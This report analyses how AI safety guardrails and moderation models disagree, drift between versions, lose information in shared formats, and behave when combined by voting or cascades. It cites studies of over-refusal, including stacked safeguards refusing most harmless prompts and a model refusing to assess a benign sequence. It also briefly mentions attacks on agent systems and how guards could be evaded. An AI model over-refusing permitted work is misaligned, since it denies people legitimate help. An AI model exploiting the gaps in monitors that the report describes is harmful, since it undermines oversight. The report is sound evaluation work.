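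The researchers asked the models to quote the rules behind each decision. When Gemma and Qwen chose the same label, they cited the rules with similar frequency (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match). When they chose different labels, the correlation fell to 0.58. The models produced these quotations after giving their verdicts, so the quotations may be justifications rather than causes. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and often could not agree on which model had made the better decision (kappa 0.27). Since people who know the policy were this divided, it would be wrong to count most of these disagreements as plain errors, because the policy's wording leaves part of the boundary open.

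Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged and raised agreement between most pairs of models. Adding only the reasons for the rules had little effect on agreement and sometimes lowered it slightly.

Majumdar and colleagues describe each model's verdicts as stable because 95% to 96% of random posts kept the same verdict however much of the policy Gemma or Qwen received. But the remaining 4% to 5% is 40 to 50 posts, more than the roughly 27 that people judged unsafe. When the researchers replaced most of the written policy with examples of past decisions, Gemma kept the same label on 82% of the posts Bluesky had labelled, so its labels changed about as often as they would have if the researchers had switched to Qwen.

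### A guard model that kept its old categories

Majumdar and colleagues also ran Llama Guard 4 twice, first with its own categories and then with Bluesky's. They compared it with Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model they treat as its base.

| | Llama Guard 4, own categories | Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations' posts flagged (all safe) | 15.3% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
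| Unsafe posts caught, random set | 42% | 50% | 83% |
| Unsafe posts caught, labelled by Bluesky | 53% | 61% | 96% |
| Unsafe posts caught, lookalikes | 47% | 52% | 93% |

Bluesky's policy removed about four-fifths of the gap between Llama Guard and Scout in false alarms on the organisations' posts, but only a tenth to a fifth of the gap in unsafe posts caught. The policy was much better at stopping Llama Guard from flagging posts than at making it flag ones it had not flagged before.

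Many of the posts Llama Guard missed belonged to categories that Bluesky's policy named and defined. It often passed graphic images, as well as targeted insults and profanity, which the policy calls "rude". Llama Guard's own list has no category for either. It also marked some nudity as safe, although its own list covers pictures of nude adults. These are errors under Bluesky's policy, but many probably began as differences in coverage between the policy and Llama Guard's own list, which persisted after it was instructed to use the policy.

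The comparison isn't perfectly fair to Llama Guard. Scout is a much larger model, and Meta designed Llama Guard for conversations with chatbots, not for social media. The paper's appendix indicates that Llama Guard received the labels and detailed rules without the community guidelines. But Meta tells developers they can customise the categories, and these results suggest that a developer who adds one should test whether the model applies it. Shieldstral, a newer guard model built to accept any policy, had the opposite problem and flagged 34% of the random posts.

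### Changing only the definition

*What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, kept the prompt and the test sentences fixed and changed only the definition of hate speech. Two small models, Llama 3 (8B) and Qwen2.5 (7B), each labelled 3,728 sentences under seven definitions, three of which are shown in the table. The last column gives the minimum share of sentences the two models must have labelled differently, based on how many harmless and hateful sentences each one flagged.

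| Definition | Llama 3: harmless flagged, hateful missed | Qwen2.5: harmless flagged, hateful missed | Smallest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (explicit abuse of a protected group) | 43%, 3% | 31%, 5% | 5.1% |
| Based on Reddit's policy | 32%, 6% | 28%, 3% | 2.5% |
| Based on Croatian criminal law | 47%, 2% | 21%, 18% | 19.1% |

Llama flagged more harmless sentences under the Croatian definition, which concerns public incitement to violence or hatred, than under any other definition, while Qwen flagged its fewest. Giving two guardrails the same definition can therefore increase their disagreement if one interprets it broadly and the other narrowly. The smallest possible disagreement was half as large under the Reddit definition as under the basic one, but actual disagreement may have been much larger under both, so this doesn't show that better wording halved it.

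Most of this variation doesn't show in the accuracy scores. Llama's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% under all seven definitions, while the number of sentences it missed ranged from 53 to 179. Dragomir also scored every definition against the same labels, so some of the verdicts counted as errors may be correct. One test sentence reads "I care more about the dirt under my shoe than about women". It is contemptuous, but a court might not consider it incitement, and Qwen may have been right to pass sentences like it under the Croatian definition.

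Llama 3 made some mistakes whatever the definition. It wrongly flagged between 66% and 97% of the sentences that quoted hate speech to oppose it, even though some definitions made exceptions for condemnation or reporting. It seems to have judged the quoted words instead of the speaker's purpose. Rewriting the definition would not have solved this problem for Llama 3, though newer and larger models may do better.

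### Changing only the threshold

No published experiment seems to have matched the thresholds of several guardrails and counted the disagreement that remains. A fair test would adjust each threshold until every guardrail flagged the same share of items. Setting them all to 0.5 would not be fair, because the same score can mean different things on different scales. Any disagreement left after the adjustment would come from the other four causes.

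The closest evidence covers only one tool. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gervais and others that compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility. Even at the best threshold, the F1 score was only 0.33, probably because toxicity and political incivility are different concepts.

By contrast, a lower threshold would have improved Perspective's results on ToxiGen, described earlier. The same tool can have a threshold problem on one task and a definition problem on another, so a team needs to check how the tool ranks texts before adjusting the threshold.

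### Updates that change the labels

OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint, and that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. Suppose a website hides any picture with a violence score above 0.8. The war film frame in OpenAI's guide scores 0.86, so the website would hide it. If an upgraded model scored the same frame at 0.78, the website would show it without any change to its rule. The guide's examples request the model as "omni-moderation-latest", and the sample response gives the same name. Someone reading a log that kept only this name could not tell which version had produced a score.

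Developers who download a guard model can keep the same version, but they face a similar problem when they replace it. Llama Guard 2 had 11 categories, according to *Meta Llama Guard 2 8B*, a page by Featherless, which hosts open models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had 14, but Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B* lists 13 for the smaller version, so developers need to know the model's size to tell which list it uses.

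The category codes changed too. S9 meant hate in Llama Guard 2, but in Llama Guard 3 and 4 it means weapons of mass destruction, and hate is S10. A dashboard that counted S9 verdicts across the upgrade would wrongly show a fall in hate speech. Behaviour can also change when a category is kept. Llama Guard 4 still has a privacy category, but it caught far fewer of Poly-Guard's data protection items than Llama Guard 2 did.

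Perspective is the best-documented case of unannounced change. Jigsaw retrained it repeatedly without giving users version numbers they could select. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all. It had good reason to retrain the model, because slurs and coded language change, but researchers had used Perspective's scores as if they were fixed.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, which Perspective had first scored by September 2020. In February 2023, 11,676 prompts scored above the usual threshold of 0.5, down from 21,744, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had changed the other way. Because the changes were so heavily in one direction, the scale itself seems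 to have shifted, making the same threshold more lenient.

The change affected published comparisons. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, ranked 37 language models partly by how often Perspective scored their output as toxic, but it had scored the models at different times. HELM had been running for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs together. The results changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same.

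Researchers who design ways to make models less toxic had the same problem when they copied older methods' scores from earlier papers. For UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, the average of the worst toxicity scores for the same text fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication. The older methods' scores changed by different amounts, so UDDIA looked more toxic relative to them after rescoring than it had in the original paper.

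### Detecting change with a fixed test set

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A product team can do the same whenever its guardrail's maker announces an update, and at regular intervals in case the maker doesn't:

1. Choose a fixed set of items that covers every category the product relies on, with extra items near the threshold.
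2. Run the guardrail twice before any update, to learn how much its verdicts vary by chance.
3. Store each item with its score, label, category, threshold and date, along with the version where the maker provides one.
4. Run the same items again after each update and compare the new results with the stored ones, item by item.

The pattern of changes helps identify the cause. If scores shift but keep their order, the team can probably restore the old behaviour by moving its threshold. If the changes are concentrated in one category, the maker may have redefined or removed it. Scattered changes in both directions suggest new errors or corrections, and people would need to review those items to find out which. Comparing only the total number of flags would miss changes that cancel out, such as 30 new flags and 30 lost ones.

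A small set is enough to detect a big change. About one in ten of the RealToxicityPrompts items changed label, so a random sample of 100 would probably have included about ten that changed. Detecting a small change takes more items. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen items changes, the true rate of change among similar items is probably below 0.3%.

Social scientists call this kind of stability test–retest reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, follows Jacobs and Wallach in separating it from construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A guardrail that wrongly flagged every mention of gay people would still pass a stability test. A fixed set of items also can't show how a guardrail handles slurs coined after the team chose the items, so the team should add new items over time and report the results for those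 items separately.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not offer direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to compare a replacement with Perspective on those texts. A team that wants the same comparison for its own content has to score that content with Perspective before the service closes.

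## What goes wrong when verdicts are combined?

A product that combines several guardrails can do worse than its best guardrail alone. Researchers have measured two causes. Language models that judge safety often miss the same items, and a stack in which any layer can block may refuse far more harmless requests than its layers do separately. Two other failures occur because verdicts from different guardrails mean different things. Software that converts verdicts to a shared format can turn "doubtful" into "unsafe" and "not checked" into "safe", and a vote can overrule the only guardrail that covers a harm. Documentation and arithmetic show how the last two failures happen, but nobody seems to have measured how often they change decisions in working products.

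### Translation into one format

Each guardrail normally needs its own code to prepare inputs and read outputs, which makes guardrails hard to compare. Mozilla.ai built the open-source tool any-guardrail to give them a common interface, as it explains in *Introducing any-guardrail*. With the tool, every guardrail returns the same type of result, so a developer can swap one for another without changing the application, according to the reference page *Types*. The main field, "valid", is either true or false. Other fields hold a score, a list of categories, an action and the guardrail's original output.

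For each guardrail, an adapter (a piece of translating code) decides how to fill these fields.

| Guardrail | Content is invalid if | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | OpenAI flags it, or its highest category score is above 0.5 | Highest category score |
| WildGuard | The request or the reply is harmful | Empty |
| Qwen3Guard | The label is "unsafe" or, by default, "controversial" | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

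The OpenAI adapter, described in *OpenAI Moderation*, can reject content that OpenAI did not flag, because it also applies its own score threshold of 0.5. If a message scored 0.55 for violence without a flag, the result would still be "invalid", and a reader might wrongly attribute that judgement to OpenAI. Developers can change the threshold, but raising it to 0.9 would not make the adapter more lenient than OpenAI, because the adapter rejects anything OpenAI flags. How often the adapter's threshold changes the result depends on OpenAI's own thresholds, which are unpublished. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that the endpoint began to flag hate speech at about 0.40. If so, the adapter's 0.5 threshold would not lead to any additional rejections for hate speech.

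The WildGuard adapter also reduces WildGuard's three answers to one. It marks an exchange invalid whenever the request is harmful, even if the assistant refused it. In AI2's example, a user asks how to rob a bank and the assistant refuses. A product that hid every invalid reply would hide that refusal.

According to *Taxonomy*, WildGuard returns no probability, so its adapter leaves the score empty, as do the adapters of other guardrails that return only labels. If a product averages scores, its decision can depend on how it treats the empty ones. Suppose a message scores 0.6 from OpenAI and 0.5 from Qwen3Guard, WildGuard labels it harmful, and the product blocks averages above 0.5. If the product skips the empty score, the average is 0.55 and it blocks the message. If it counts the empty score as 0, WildGuard's harmful verdict lowers the average to 0.37 and the message passes.

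The two main fields of a single result can conflict when content is "controversial". The adapter in *Qwen3Guard* marks such content invalid by default and scores it 0.5. A developer who applied the OpenAI adapter's rule to that score, rejecting only what is above 0.5, would accept the content. Developers could also misread the score as a medium level of harm, which is not what the label means.

Counting "controversial" as "unsafe" catches more harmful content but lowers precision, as it did in Harsh and colleagues' test, so a product could reasonably count it either way. But once the label has become "invalid", software that receives only that field cannot treat controversial items differently from unsafe ones, or send only the controversial items to a person for review.

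Default thresholds can also change a guardrail's policy. The adapter for Azure's content safety service defaults to a severity threshold of 2, which is "low" on Azure's scale. A product that rejects content at that threshold will reject mildly hateful messages that Microsoft's default would allow.

Mozilla.ai's tool preserves much of what "valid" leaves out. The Qwen3Guard adapter stores the original label in a separate field, and the OpenAI adapter stores the whole response. A product loses this information when it logs or combines only the true-or-false field. Mozilla.ai also warns that a guardrail's categories may not match a company's needs.

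### Missing verdicts read as "safe"

A guardrail may give no verdict on a message because it doesn't cover that type of harm, because the check failed, or because the model refused to judge. If the shared format has only two values, software has to record each of these cases as "safe" or "unsafe".

Harms that a guardrail doesn't check for are the easiest to overlook. Mozilla.ai's catalogue, *Guardrails*, lists detectors for prompt injection, personal data, off-topic text and unsupported claims alongside general safety models, and they all use the same "valid" field. If a user asks plainly how to poison a neighbour, a prompt-injection detector can correctly return "valid", because the message contains no injection. A voting system that counted this as a vote for "safe" would wrongly assume that the detector had ruled out other harms too. Developers can avoid this by checking Mozilla.ai's records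 of what each guardrail covers.

When a check fails to produce a verdict, a product can block the content (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Mozilla.ai's WildGuard and Qwen3Guard adapters fail closed if they cannot read the model's answer, and they record the failure separately. MuleSoft's gateway, which connects applications to Bedrock Guardrails, returns error 403 for a policy violation and 503 for a failed check. Customers can choose to let unchecked traffic through instead. WSO2 offers a similar option, "Passthrough on Error". In either gateway, a log that recorded only whether messages passed would not distinguish unchecked messages from those Bedrock had found acceptable.

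Slow models can produce the same problem. Future AGI's *Guardrails* is the manual for a toolkit that runs several guard models together and, by default, gives each one second to answer. The manual lists a typical response time of about one second for WildGuard and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, so some calls to them will probably time out. The toolkit blocks the message by default when that happens, which means a harmless message could fail only because a model was slow. If the developer changed this setting to let messages through after a timeout, a harmful message could pass for the same reason.

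In January 2024, a developer posted a case on OpenAI's forum under the title *GPT-4 content_filter_error*. The response had the normal finish reason, "stop", and an empty set of filter results, but a separate field reported a filter error with the message "The contents are not filtered". The reply was blank, so the user received nothing harmful. However, software that checked only for filtered categories would have recorded a clean result.

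Detect-only results can disappear in a similar way. AWS's *apply_guardrail*, the technical reference for Bedrock's checking service, lists an overall "action" field and a separate "detected" field for each finding. In detect mode, an adapter that read only "action" would probably translate a detected violation as "safe", while one that read "detected" would translate it as "unsafe".

Models can refuse to judge the very inputs for which a verdict matters most. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how well AI models screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the benign sequences. The measured share of toxins caught changed by about a factor of ten depending on whether the researchers excluded refusals or counted them as warnings. Counting refusals as "safe" would have entered a "safe" verdict for most of the toxins in any later vote. But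 a refusal doesn't always indicate a hazard. Claude Haiku 4.5's only alarm in the test was a refusal to assess a benign sequence, on the ground that it contained invalid characters.

Results can also depend on whether an escalation to human review counts as catching a dangerous action. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) had four language models judge actions proposed by AI agents, and one of them often answered "review" instead of "block". This judge missed 1.4% of 560 dangerous actions if "review" counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it counted as a miss. The choice reversed five of the study's conclusions, and in each case this judge looked better when "review" counted as a catch. The right count depends on whether a person is available to do the review.

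### A million messages and three guardrails

Even when verdicts are translated accurately, the rule for combining them has a large effect. Suppose a product receives a million messages, of which 1% (10,000) are harmful. It runs three guardrails with independent errors, each with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| Rule | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
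| One guardrail alone | 8,000 (80%) | 19,800 | 29% |
| Block if any guardrail flags | 9,920 (99.2%) | 58,220 | 15% |
| Block if at least two flag | 8,960 (89.6%) | 1,172 | 88% |
| Block only if all three flag | 5,120 (51.2%) | 8 | 99.8% |

Under "block if any flags", a harmful message gets through only if all three guardrails miss it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. All three pass a harmless message in 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 94.1% of cases, so the product blocks the other 5.9%, or about 58,000 harmless messages. If the product blocks a message only when all three flag it, recall falls to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%, but it blocks only 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0008% of harmless messages.

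Majority voting looks best here because it has higher recall and fewer false alarms than a single guardrail, but this depends on all three guardrails checking for the same thing.

Suppose instead that only one of them covers a particular harm, such as help with cyberattacks. It still catches 80% of these messages, while the other two flag them at their false positive rate of 2%. A majority now requires the first guardrail to flag the message and at least one of the others to flag it by accident, or both of the others to do so:

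0.8 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.98) + 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 3.2%

Adding two guardrails has cut recall for this harm from 80% to about 3%. Recall would be 81% if a flag from any one guardrail were enough to block, and 0.03% if all three had to flag.

The 3% is a calculation, but coverage gaps this large exist, such as the one between Bedrock Guardrails and Azure on Kang and colleagues' cybersecurity items. A product could avoid the problem by counting votes only from guardrails that cover the category, so that the one relevant guardrail decides alone, but its developers would need to know what each guardrail covers.

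A cascade, in which one guardrail's result determines whether a second one runs, also has a built-in combining rule. If the second guardrail checks only what the first one flags, and the product blocks only when both flag, recall is 64% and there are about 400 false alarms. This takes little extra compute because the second guardrail checks fewer than 3% of messages, but it cannot catch the 2,000 harmful messages that the first one passed. If the second guardrail instead checks what the first one passes, the cascade works like "block if any flags", and the second guardrail has to check over 97% of messages.

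### When guardrails make the same mistakes

The figures in the table assume that errors are independent. If two guardrails tend to miss the same messages, a second one adds less protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that check the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If ρ is 0, the combined miss rate is p₁p₂.

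Yang's study directly tests whether guardrails miss the same dangerous actions. Two of the language-model judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

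Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the layers' joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of their miss rates. The two judges were equivalent to 1.3 independent layers, while the rules and the judge were equivalent to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. An OpenAI judge and a DeepSeek judge were equivalent to about 1.3 layers when "review" counted as a miss.

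*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern in larger panels, though not on a safety task. The judges had to decide whether one statement contradicts another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, so no voting rule could have corrected those items. If the errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

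Guardrails with very different training can still make correlated errors, because they can miss the same hard items. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, depending on how the study measured difficulty.

Correlation also affects false alarms. Suppose the three guardrails in the earlier example behave as a single guardrail on 40% of messages and make independent errors on the rest. The errors of each pair then have a correlation of 0.4, for both misses and false alarms.

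| Rule | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if any guardrail flags | 91.5% | 42,900 | 18% |
| Block if at least two flag | 85.8% | 8,600 | 50% |
| Block only if all three flag | 62.7% | 7,900 | 44% |

The rule that requires all three systems to flag a message changes the most, with false alarms rising from 8 to about 7,900. A company that chose this rule because "three separate systems confirmed it" would be wrong more than half the time when all three flag a message. The exact numbers depend on the assumed form of correlation, but any tendency for the systems to flag the same harmless messages makes their agreement weaker evidence of harm.

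Some published guarantees depend on the independence that these studies call into question. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) proposes detecting prompt injection by a vote among one model's internal layers, and derives a limit on false alarms by assuming that non-adjacent layers err approximately independently. For a majority vote among ten layers, each with a 10% error rate, the limit is about 4%. If the layers always made the same mistakes, the error rate would stay at 10%.

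Not all errors overlap this much. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether four judges changed their verdicts when researchers reworded a policy without changing its meaning. For every pair of judges, both changed their verdict on less than 20% of the items where at least one did. The paper suggests that a majority vote among stronger judges could cancel out many of these changes, but does not test this. Voting may therefore help more with instability than with blind spots that the judges share.

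Low correlation also doesn't always mean that voting will help. Two guardrails that look for different harms will often disagree, and their misses may appear unrelated. A majority vote among such systems discards correct verdicts, as in the cyberattack example, rather than averaging out random errors.

### Combining rules in use

Future AGI's toolkit offers four rules for combining guard models: fail the content if any model flags it (the default), if all do, if a majority do, or if a weighted score crosses a threshold. An example in the manual applies majority voting to two models. With only two models, a strict majority requires both to flag the content, so if each independently caught 80% of harmful content, together they would catch 64%, less than either would alone.

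The toolkit also has a setting called "flag", which allows content but marks it. A message flagged by OpenAI's endpoint fails under the "any" rule, but a category that the developer has set to "flag" lets the message through.

Verdicts can also be combined inside a single guardrail. A version of Qwen3Guard for live text judges each token (a word or part of a word) as it arrives. Mozilla.ai's adapter, *Qwen3Guard-Stream*, reports the worst severity found anywhere in the exchange. One "controversial" token in a 1,000-token reply therefore makes an otherwise safe exchange "controversial", and longer replies have more chances to trigger a false alarm.

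Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, present a system from Oracle that protects groups of AI agents. Each guardrail reports whether it found a violation, and the developer's settings assign one of four responses. When guardrails disagree, the system uses the most restrictive response, in this order:

1. **Block** stops the message or action.
2. **Confirmation** pauses it until the user approves.
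3. **Reflection** lets it continue but gives the agent feedback so that it can correct itself.
4. **Allow** lets it continue without comment.

Access-control systems have long used similar rules for combining decisions. In MAS-Guard, the ordering makes the outcome predictable and avoids the need for another model to settle disagreements, but one mistaken "block" overrides every other verdict. The ordering works because each guardrail's findings lead to one of the same four responses. A developer could not use it to rank another company's "flagged", which might mean any of the four.

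### Measured gains from ensembles and cascades

Combining guardrails can help considerably when they catch different things. Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard on six benchmarks with agents based on three models. Between 27% and 31% of attacks succeeded without guardrails, compared with 4% to 9% with MAS-Guard. On harmless tasks, the agents' overall performance stayed within a range the researchers had set in advance from the statistical uncertainty in the unguarded results.

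Different parts of the system helped against different attacks. For the agent based on GPT-5.6 Terra, checks on individual agents cut the success rate of attacks that waste the model's reasoning from 34.5% to 0. For attacks that spread instructions between agents, the same checks cut the success rate only from 24.0% to 23.8%. Adding checks on what agents may say to one another cut it to 12.0%. These results support combining guardrails with different jobs. They don't show that "most restrictive wins" is the best rule, because the study did not test another rule on the same verdicts.

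Yang's results also support mixing methods. Three judges from the same company together failed to block 32 of the 560 dangerous actions. Adding a fourth judge, from another company, blocked 13 of those 32, while adding the text-matching rules blocked 28. Testing each guardrail alone would not have revealed this difference. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the combined system blocked no additional actions because the judges already blocked the ones the new rules caught.

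Adding a different method isn't enough if it performs badly on the task. The original rules missed 52.9% of the actions involving cloud services and similar systems. On a set of risky code from another research team, every layer missed most cases, and pairing rules with a judge helped less. Yang tested fixed examples, so an attacker who knew the rules could probably evade them more often.

The evidence for cascades is thinner. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) puts a group of model judges after a safety classifier and reports better precision at high recall, with an average F1 score of 0.91. It reports an AUC of 0.94 for the classifier alone, but AUC and F1 are different measures, so the two figures don't show how much the judges added. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a review, warns that a cascade cannot correct errors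 that its stages share. It also notes that some guarantees for cascades only limit how far the result can differ from a stronger model's answer, which may itself be wrong.

### "Worth a look" in a queue for "confirmed"

The right combining rule depends on how the combined verdict will be used. Two teams might both receive messages marked "flagged", but a team that investigates confirmed violations needs high precision, while a team looking for early signs of trouble may accept many false alarms.

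Suppose a company staffs its review team to handle only messages that all three guardrails flag. If the guardrails' errors are independent, the team receives 5,128 messages, nearly all harmful. The company then connects a system that flags a message if any guardrail does, and the queue grows about 13-fold, to 68,140 messages. If the team still reviews 5,128, chosen at random, about 750 of them will be harmful. The new system flags 99.2% of harmful messages, but a person reviews only about 7% of all harmful messages, compared with 51% when all three guardrails had to flag a message.

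One guardrail whose flags have a looser meaning is enough to flood the system with false alarms. Suppose one of the three starts flagging anything "worth a look", which raises its recall to 95% and its false positive rate to 10%. Under "block if any flags", the system then catches 60 more harmful messages but produces about 76,000 more false alarms.

Sorting the queue by severity or by the number of guardrails that flagged each message would help, but only if the shared format keeps that information. These queue figures are based on assumed error rates, and a real team might respond by hiring reviewers or changing the threshold. The consequences are worse if the product suspends accounts without human review, since most suspended users would have sent something harmless.

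### Do strict rules fail safe?

The case for "block if any flags" is that missing a harmful message can be worse than blocking a harmless one. A user can rephrase a harmless question that was blocked, but a company may be unable to undo the damage from a payment to a fraudster or instructions for a weapon. The rule also protects against gaps in coverage, because one competent guardrail can stop a message that the others don't recognise. Of the three rules in the example, only this one keeps recall near 80% for a harm that a single guardrail covers.

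Whether the extra catches justify the false alarms depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Compared with one guardrail, the "any" rule catches 1,920 more harmful messages and blocks about 38,400 more harmless ones, or 20 false alarms for each extra catch. Compared with majority voting, it raises about 59 more false alarms per extra catch. If only 0.1% of messages were harmful, the first figure would rise to about 200. A company might accept that many false alarms for requests about biological weapons but not for swearing, so using one rule for every category makes little sense.

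The drawbacks of extra safeguards can also far outweigh the benefits. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, and let any one of them block. They attacked the system and also tested it on 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
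| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

The six extra safeguards stopped two more of the 300 attacks and more than tripled the refusals of harmless prompts. The difference in attacks stopped could easily be due to chance. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the full system refused 398.

Testing the safeguards one at a time would have underestimated how often the combined system refused harmless prompts. Each safeguard alone refused between 8 and 39 of the 100 harmless prompts, and 60 prompts were refused by at least one. The combined system refused those 60 and another 23. Two of the safeguards changed the prompt or the model's instructions, so the layers affected one another. The numbers may be lower for current models and for guardrails that only return verdicts, but the experiment shows that adding up separate test results can be too optimistic.

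Failing closed has a similar trade-off. In the three-guardrail example, suppose that each check fails at random on 1% of messages. Under "block if any flags", failing closed instead of open stops only about 12 more harmful messages, because the other guardrails usually catch what the failed one would have caught, but it blocks roughly 28,200 more harmless ones. Failing open is riskier if an attacker can cause the failure, for example with an input that the guardrails cannot process, or if one outage disables all three. It would then remove the protection when an attacker could exploit this.

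Blocking an agent's action can also do harm. If a false alarm stops an agent from cancelling a fraudulent payment or revoking a stolen password, the danger remains. MAS-Guard's intermediate responses could reduce this harm, because a doubtful action can prompt a question to the user instead of a block. Several of the rival guardrails that Kachuee and colleagues tested also reduced the number of successful attacks, but agents using them often completed fewer legitimate tasks.

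## What has happened where one team or organisation acts on another's verdict?

In the clearest documented failure caused by a label's meaning, Amazon ticked the "Generative AI" checkbox on about 380,000 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2025. Journalists took this to mean that AI had made the images. Amazon had been scanning the data it uses to train AI, and it says none of the images were AI-made. In other well-known cases, ambiguous labels explain less of what went wrong than missing data, privacy law or a decision about when to call the police. Much of the evidence comes from organisations that blame one another, so it is more reliable about what happened than about who was at fault.

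### Reports to the CyberTipline

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives platforms' legally required reports of child sexual abuse material through its CyberTipline. Before passing a report to the police, NCMEC tries to work out where the offender and the victim are. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

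Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, interviewed 66 people who work with these reports, including police officers, prosecutors and staff at platforms and NCMEC. Their main finding was that two reports can look almost identical to an officer, even when investigating one would uncover ongoing abuse and investigating the other would find nothing. The platform is stating that it found something it has to report, but the officer needs to know whether a child is in danger now, and where. A platform can mark a report as urgent, but that doesn't settle the question, because NCMEC may decide not to escalate it.

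Certain illegal images circulate widely as memes because people share them in outrage or as a joke. The reporting form has a box for marking these images, but platforms often fail to tick it, and officers then spend time closing reports that were never likely to lead to an abuser. This causes some of the confusion, because an empty box could mean either that the image is not a meme or that nobody checked.

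NCMEC's own labels can also be ambiguous. It calls a report a "referral" if the company has provided enough information for the police to act, and "informational" if the company has provided too little or if the image is viral and NCMEC has received it many times. An officer can't tell from the "informational" label whether the company needs to send more details or the image is viral, in which case there may be nothing more to find.

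Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a summary of the same study, says that NCMEC hesitates to give companies written best practices for filling in the form because of a legal risk. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that NCMEC is a government entity or agent. If it told platforms what to look for, a court might treat their searches as warrantless government searches and exclude the evidence. The summary suggests that a different non-profit publish a list of the most important fields.

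### Whether a person opened the file

Another box on the form, "File Viewed by Company", has legal consequences. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software found that attachments to Wilson's emails matched images that Google employees had previously viewed and classified as child pornography. Google reported the attachments to NCMEC without anyone opening them, and NCMEC forwarded them unopened. A police officer in San Diego then opened them without a warrant and described them in his applications to search Wilson's email account and home.

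The court held that the officer had violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they may not go further without a warrant. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit’s Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* (2021) explains that the officer went further than Google because nobody at Google had looked at these files. Wilson's lawyer argued in Bloomberg Law's *Google-Flagged Child Porn Case Shows Court Split on Privacy* (2021) that opening a file reveals much more private information than a match does.

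Google's verdict may have been accurate. A match with an image that a person has already classified can be better evidence than a reviewer's quick look at a new image. But the officer also needed to know who had opened the file, which he could not learn from the match. Two other appeals courts had allowed police to open unviewed files in similar circumstances, and the Stanford researchers asked the Supreme Court to settle the question.

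Platforms also often leave the "viewed" box empty. Grossman and colleagues note that an empty box does not prove that nobody looked, but NCMEC and many police forces have to proceed as if it did. NCMEC stopped checking such files before passing them on, and many officers get a warrant before opening them. At the time of the study, platforms had to keep reported material for only 90 days, so it was often gone by the time police asked for more. Clearer reporting could save officers from seeking warrants for files that someone did view, but for files that nobody viewed, the delay comes from the law.

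### A million reports from one company

In 2025 Amazon sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports from automated scans of public web data that it planned to use for training. People at Amazon later reviewed the reports and confirmed 4,376, about one in 251. Amazon (2026) said in a letter to the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that it had retracted the other 1,093,671 as false positives.

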